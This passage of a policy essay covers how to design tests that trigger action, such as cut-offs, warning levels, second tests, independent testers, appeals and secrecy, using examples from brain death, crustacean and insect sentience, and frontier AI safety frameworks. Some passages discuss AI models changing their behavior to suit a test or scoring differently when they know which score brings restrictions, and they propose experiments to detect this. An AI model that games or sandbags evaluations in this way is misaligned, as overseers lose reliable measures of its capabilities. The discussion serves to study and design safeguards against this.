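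A state that called brain death a legal fiction would also have to explain why organ donation may continue, because surgeons are supposed to take vital organs only from the dead. Joffe and colleagues would drop the requirement that donors be dead, provided that the rules on consent and the laws on killing changed too. *Rethinking brain death as a legal fiction* reports that critics call the fiction account deceptive and undemocratic, and it accepts that a fiction must be open to be justified. Leaving the law as it is also has drawbacks, since families have brought dozens of lawsuits to keep brain-dead relatives on ventilators, according to NYU Langone Health. In a review of 41 organisations' views on the statute, 34 wanted to revise it but disagreed about how. The commission drafting a new version suspended its work in September 2023.

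### The rival views under the same pressure

Gaming is as much a problem for proposals to validate a test before adopting it. Researchers usually validate a test on subjects who have nothing to gain from the result, but its error rates may change once a law attaches consequences to it. Validation before adoption is therefore not enough when the tested party can adapt to the test, although it stays reliable for longer with crabs, which cannot adapt.

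A standard that rises with the stakes may be even more vulnerable to gaming. It relies most heavily on a test when a mistake would be most harmful, which is often when people have the most to gain by gaming it. The higher rate of suspected feigning among defendants charged with murder or robbery fits this pattern. An official who wants a particular outcome can also adjust his estimate of the stakes as well as his reading of the test result.

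Fixed categories such as age are less prone to both problems, but they lose this advantage when the tested party controls the category, as a developer controls how much computing power it uses.

Confusing triggers with findings weakens the case for thresholds more than it weakens the alternatives. Someone who acts only on a validated test can honestly report a finding, whereas a defender of triggers relies on officials and the public to remember, perhaps for decades, that the law acted without a finding. The example of brain death suggests that they may not remember. Bernat notes that surveys have long shown doctors, nurses and the public misunderstanding what brain death means, and many people do not realise that it is a legal standard for death.

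Much of the disagreement about gaming can be tested. Testers could give a model the same capability test with and without telling it which score would bring restrictions, as Hsu and Arnesen did with the purpose of a safety evaluation. If its scores hardly changed across many tests, published thresholds would be safer than they now seem. For people, researchers could compare scores before and after a rule takes effect and check whether unusually many fall just on the favourable side of the threshold. They would also need an outside measure, such as crashes for drivers, to tell gaming from real improvement.

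A developer and an outside group could separately test the same models, each fixing its methods in advance, to find out whether a tester's stake in the outcome shifts the results. One disagreement would prove little, but if the developer's results were more favourable for model after model, its stake would be a likely cause. Researchers could also study whether people mistake a decision triggered by a test for a scientific finding. They could tell some people that the law protects crabs "as a precaution" and others that it "recognises them as sentient", then ask both groups a month later what scientists have shown and which further protections they would support.

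## How to design a test that is meant to trigger action

People who draft a triggering rule can limit how much gaming, delay and careless wording weaken it. But each precaution has drawbacks, and some conflict with each other.

### Setting the cut-off

The drafter should choose the cut-off with the lowest expected loss, which is often not the one with the fewest errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where 100 have the property and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the lenient cut-off produces more errors than the strict one but less than half as much harm. To compare expected losses, the drafter has to estimate how common the property is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

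Both estimates can be rough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) puts a range on an uncertain estimate and checks whether the same threshold stays best throughout that range. In the example, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the lenient cut-off is best as long as between 3.4 and 41 percent of cases have the property. A ministry whose experts put the figure anywhere from 5 to 30 percent could adopt that cut-off without settling their disagreement.

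This method is politically difficult because the ministry has to publish a figure for how much worse one error is than the other, and opponents will attack that figure. The reviewers who proposed the five-of-eight threshold for sentience avoided that argument by giving no such figure, but as a result nobody can check whether five is the right number.

### Fixing the action and the default

A company that waits to see a test result before choosing its response can usually find a reason to choose a mild one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends setting thresholds before development, partly because safeguards against the worst risks can take a long time to prepare. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

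A complete rule can be short. For example, if a model completes more than six of ten named tasks, the company turns on its classifiers before release. It also turns them on if the testers have not finished within 30 days. Without this default, the company would gain from slow testing. But such a definite rule will sometimes be wrong in ways nobody foresaw, which is partly why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024.

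Few companies' thresholds are this definite. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that all its members' thresholds for biological weapons refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, so developers must still judge how much help is too much. Nine months later, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still listed the meaning of "significantly enable" as an open question for cyberattacks. Companies also often fail to specify who is receiving the help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that a model's danger may depend on whether a novice or an expert is using it.

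A threshold for extra help also needs a baseline, meaning the tools with which the company compares its model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two possible baselines, the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2023, and the tools available now. The second allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a company acts only if a new model raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 10 percent over existing models. Ten successive models that each raised it by 5 percent would never trigger the rule, but together they would raise it by 63 percent. A fixed year prevents this, but may require a company to guard against help that anyone can already get elsewhere.

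The formula for the action probability suggests a way to use both baselines. The tools available elsewhere affect how much harm a safeguard would prevent, but not what the model can do. A company could therefore use the fixed-year baseline to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and the current baseline to decide in advance how strong the safeguards attached to that threshold should be.

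### Combining several results

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to use several biological evaluations together, because a single one is unlikely to be decisive, though it admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. This is good advice for reaching a finding, but it works poorly for triggering action if staff weigh the evidence only after seeing it, because they are then free to reach either conclusion. They could keep the trigger by specifying beforehand how the results combine, for instance by acting if any three of five tests are positive.

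The eight sentience criteria already have such a rule. Fischer and colleagues defend it and propose three refinements to reduce false alarms without adding many misses.

One option is to weight the criteria and the quality of the evidence. In an illustration by Fischer and colleagues, valuing painkillers when injured might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points and robust evidence all of them. If the other six criteria were also worth one point each, an animal with robust evidence of valuing painkillers and of three other traits would score five out of nine, the same as an animal with robust evidence of five other traits. An animal with weak evidence on all eight criteria would score only 2.25. Fischer and colleagues admit that the exact numbers may be somewhat arbitrary, but people who disagree about the weights can try their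 own and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, they have no reason to delay the decision.

They would also distinguish an animal that researchers have not tested from one that failed a good test, and would count only the failure against the animal. For now, this would make little difference for insects, because only one study in the 2022 review, on whether bees or their relatives value painkillers, would count differently. They advise against making any single trait a requirement, because a requirement can only exclude animals and would probably cause more misses than it would prevent false alarms.

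The last refinement is to use what biologists know about evolution when extending evidence from one species to another. Nobody has evidence on pain receptors across the whole flea order, but fleas are closely related to flies, and no insect species studied so far completely lacks the genes for the ion channels these receptors use. This is some evidence that fleas have the receptors too. The reasoning doesn't work for traits that appear and disappear too easily. Fischer and colleagues give the analogy of social living, which evolved three times within a single subfamily of bees and disappeared as many as twelve times. One species' social behavior is therefore a poor guide to another's in that subfamily.

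These changes would make the score a better measure of the evidence but harder to use. An official can add up the present score without help, but would need specialists to determine how far a trait extends across an evolutionary tree. Weighting is probably worth this trouble. The evolutionary refinement is most useful where the present method produces an odd result, as when evidence about large social bees leads to the inclusion of thousands of species of tiny parasitic wasps.

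### Matching the action to the evidence

Fischer and colleagues also hold that a trivial precaution needs very little evidence and an expensive one needs more. A rule can reflect this only if it has several thresholds, each triggering a different action.

Suppose a full measure prevents 20 units of harm if the underlying fact holds and wastes 1 unit if it does not, while a weaker measure prevents 10 units and wastes 0.25. The weaker measure is worthwhile once the probability of the fact passes about 2.4 percent. Moving to the full measure prevents another 10 units of harm or wastes another 0.75, so it is worthwhile above about 7 percent. An institution that had only the full measure would do nothing until the probability reached 4.8 percent.

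Smaller steps also give a company less reason to deny that it has reached a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher level would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Anthropic cited this problem as a reason for rewriting the policy. However, people can dispute each step, and a company may treat a low step as a substitute for the next one.

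A strong action can also need its own test. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of threshold that companies use in sequence. The first concerns what the model could do without extra safeguards, and if the model reaches it, the company adds them. The second concerns whether the model is safe enough to release or train further with those safeguards in place. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies' frameworks commonly require some analysis of the remaining risk at the second stage. Without that analysis, a company could follow its rule exactly and still release a dangerous model with a classifier that does not work.

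### An earlier warning level

By the time testers have strong evidence of a dangerous capability, it may be too late to build safeguards against it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which discusses a government-led project to build extremely powerful AI, recommends requiring developers to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause.

A 2026 proposal applies this idea to biological weapons. It would keep Anthropic's thresholds for known and new weapons as red lines and add warning levels between them.

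It is easier to show that a model falls short of the higher threshold than to show that it has crossed it. Testers need to find only one step where the model's help is inadequate to conclude that it falls short. To conclude that it has crossed the threshold, they need evidence that it could take a team nearly all the way to a new weapon, and they cannot ethically run that experiment. Even honest testers will therefore lean towards "not crossed". Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold but introduced protections against that risk anyway, so the protections depended on the company's discretion.

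The warning levels would concern particular obstacles on the way to a weapon and use results that a company can collect, such as how long a team takes with the model's help or how much human correction the model needs. The company would commit in advance to which result would trigger stronger safeguards. The proposal gives no numbers, but the trial of Mythos 5.2 shows how a warning level might work. If the level had been reports that would take 10 working days to reproduce without the model, Mythos 5.2 (15 days) would have triggered stronger safeguards and Opus 5.5 (8.4 days) would not have, regardless of what anyone concluded about the higher threshold.

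Nobody has shown that 10 days corresponds to any particular danger, so a threshold like this would cause false alarms. It is still a reasonable basis for a light measure, such as more testing or wider use of an existing classifier, but not for a pause.

AI companies have begun to add or consider earlier thresholds. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in 2024, Google DeepMind planned to pause or run more precise tests if a model reached an early-warning score before the safeguards were ready. The April 2026 version added "tracked" capability levels below the critical ones. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add thresholds for automated AI research that are earlier or easier to measure and that require less demanding safeguards.

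The distance between the warning level and the main threshold should depend on how fast models improve and how long the company takes to notice and respond. Suppose scores rise by 5 points a month, the company tests every three months, and new safeguards take four months to build. A model could pass the warning level the day after a test, so the company might not notice for three months and would then need another four to respond. The warning level would have to be at least 35 points below the main threshold (5 × 7). If the company tested every six months, the gap would have to be 50 points, and the warning would go off for many more harmless models.

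### Confirming with a second test

An institution can also respond to a positive result with a reversible interim measure and a second test. In the example, the lenient cut-off flags 365 cases, 95 with the property and 270 without. Suppose the interim measure protects fully while it lasts, and each false alarm that the second test clears causes a loss of 0.2 units, instead of the 1 unit lost under the full action. If the second test is independent of the first and has a specificity of 80 percent, it clears 216 of the 270 false alarms. The result then depends on the second test's sensitivity.

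| Rule | Misses | Full false alarms | Cost of interim measures | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient cut-off alone | 5 | 270 | 0 | 370 |
| Second test with 95 percent sensitivity | 9.75 | 54 | 43.2 | about 292 |
| Second test with 90 percent sensitivity | 14.5 | 54 | 43.2 | about 387 |

A confirming test must rarely miss true cases, because wrongly clearing a case with the property adds 20 units of loss, whereas rightly clearing a false alarm removes only 0.8. Here the second test needs a sensitivity of at least 91 percent to be worth using. At 95 percent, it reduces the total loss by about a fifth. At 90 percent, which most people would consider good, it increases the loss.

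The second test's errors must also differ from the first's. If both used similar questions, the second would repeat many of the same false alarms. A second test with 95 percent sensitivity that cleared only 40 percent of the first test's false alarms would bring the total to about 379, which is worse than not using it. The table leaves out the cost of testing. Even the better version saves only 78 units over 365 tests, so each test must cost less than about 0.21 units.

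Organisation theorists call requiring both tests to be positive series screening. In parallel screening, one positive result is enough. If the institution gave the better second test to the 635 cleared cases instead, it would find nearly all of the five misses but add 126 false alarms. That would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 27 times as bad as a false alarm, so the relative harm of the two errors should also determine how an institution combines its tests.

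### Independent testers

A tester who loses money when a result triggers action has a reason to avoid that result. Anthropic has sensible rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in the company, and its revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. The reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the reviewers.

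But Anthropic still selects the reviewers, and its policy requires their review only in limited circumstances. Williams and Freund conclude that in the meantime the company "will effectively be grading its own homework". The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework for similar reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance warrants the same caution, since strict thresholds would restrict the Forum's own members.

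People who want the action to happen are not neutral either. Fischer and one co-author disclosed that they are directors of the Insect Welfare Research Society. This does not make their argument wrong, but a government should not leave the scoring of insects to them alone, or to laboratories that breed fruit flies. Outside testers are more independent, but they know less about the system and take longer to test it. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this kind of review yet.

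### Retesting and appeals

A test result should have an expiry date, because the test subject or the evidence about it may change. A patient may recover, a developer may improve a model after release, and a new experiment may strengthen or weaken the case for protecting shrimps. The rule should specify what happens if nobody retests by that date. For an animal, protection could continue, since the animal cannot ask for another test. For a patient, the authority to decide for her could lapse, so that the people who hold it have to arrange a new assessment to keep it.

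Frequent retesting can lower the quality of each test. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to as much as six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

Anyone subject to the action should be able to appeal if they believe the tester made a mistake, and to ask for another test. If they can also dispute the fact the test is meant to establish, the result becomes evidence rather than a trigger for action. An institution should accept this less firm rule when the action is as serious as overruling a patient's refusal of surgery, but not when it is a duty to stun crabs.

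Appeals also tend to correct false alarms but not missed dangers. A company will challenge a false alarm that delays its product, but the people endangered by a wrongly cleared model usually do not know there is anything to challenge. An institution can partly correct this imbalance by letting someone else, such as an animal welfare charity or an employee of the company, contest a negative result on behalf of those affected. Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy.

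### Wording and records

A drafter can keep a precaution from being mistaken for a finding by writing that the law treats crabs as sentient for the purposes of slaughter, rather than that crabs are sentient. Anyone who wants a further duty then has to argue for it separately. Similarly, a company can write that it is treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold. This cautious wording will persuade fewer voters and competitors, which is a drawback for an institution that wants others to follow its example.

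Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, offer a method for keeping track of such assumptions. Decision-makers would list the simplifications they rely on, what they do not understand, and whether those gaps matter. A ministry might record, for example, that it treats all decapods alike although researchers have studied only a handful of species. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are true enough for the decision being made. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that was deciding whether to use an AI programmer, but have not yet checked whether their proposed tests of a decision-maker's understanding work in practice.

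The institution also needs a record of its errors so that it can revise the threshold. Complaints bring many false alarms to light, but misses tend to stay hidden, so it must retest some of the cases it cleared. Finding no misses in a small sample is weak evidence that there are none. The lenient cut-off clears 635 cases, including 5 misses. A random sample of 100 of these cases has a 42 percent chance of containing no misses, and a sample of 300 still has a 4 percent chance.

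Retesting also requires a more accurate test, which nobody has for sentience, so a government that protects crabs cannot count its mistakes. It can still record which experiments it relied on and which results would change its decision, then check new research against that record.

### Where the demands conflict

An institution has to revise a threshold that the record shows is wrong, but people may suspect that it made the change to escape an unwelcome result. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with the changes marked, but it still lost trust when it dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund think that an honest revision is still better than a commitment the company would not keep. They are probably right, but publishing revisions does not prevent self-serving ones.

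A better safeguard is to revise the threshold only on dates set in advance, apply the change only to later tests, and require someone other than the tested party to approve any loosening. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the institution could tighten the threshold immediately in an emergency. Otherwise, it must keep the threshold until the next date, even if everyone knows it is wrong. In the example, an institution that kept the lenient cut-off after learning that only 1 percent of cases have the property would lose about 177 units more than necessary per 1,000 cases.

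Keeping a test secret makes it harder to game, but people who may lose a right or a product because of the result have a strong claim to know what the test requires. Schools deal with this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. An institution can similarly publish the ability it tests, the threshold and the action that follows from crossing it, while keeping the particular tasks secret.

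How much secrecy a test needs depends on what someone gains by preparing for it. Doctors have no reason to hide their questions from a patient, because preparing for them improves her understanding. But an AI model may learn particular answers without gaining the wider ability, or change its behavior to suit the test. The tasks in its test should therefore be kept secret, even from the developer, so an outside tester is needed.

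A developer cannot mount a serious appeal without seeing the tasks that its model passed. The tester could disclose those tasks for the appeal and then retire them, but the replacements might be easier or harder. The tester would have to check their difficulty before applying the same threshold again.
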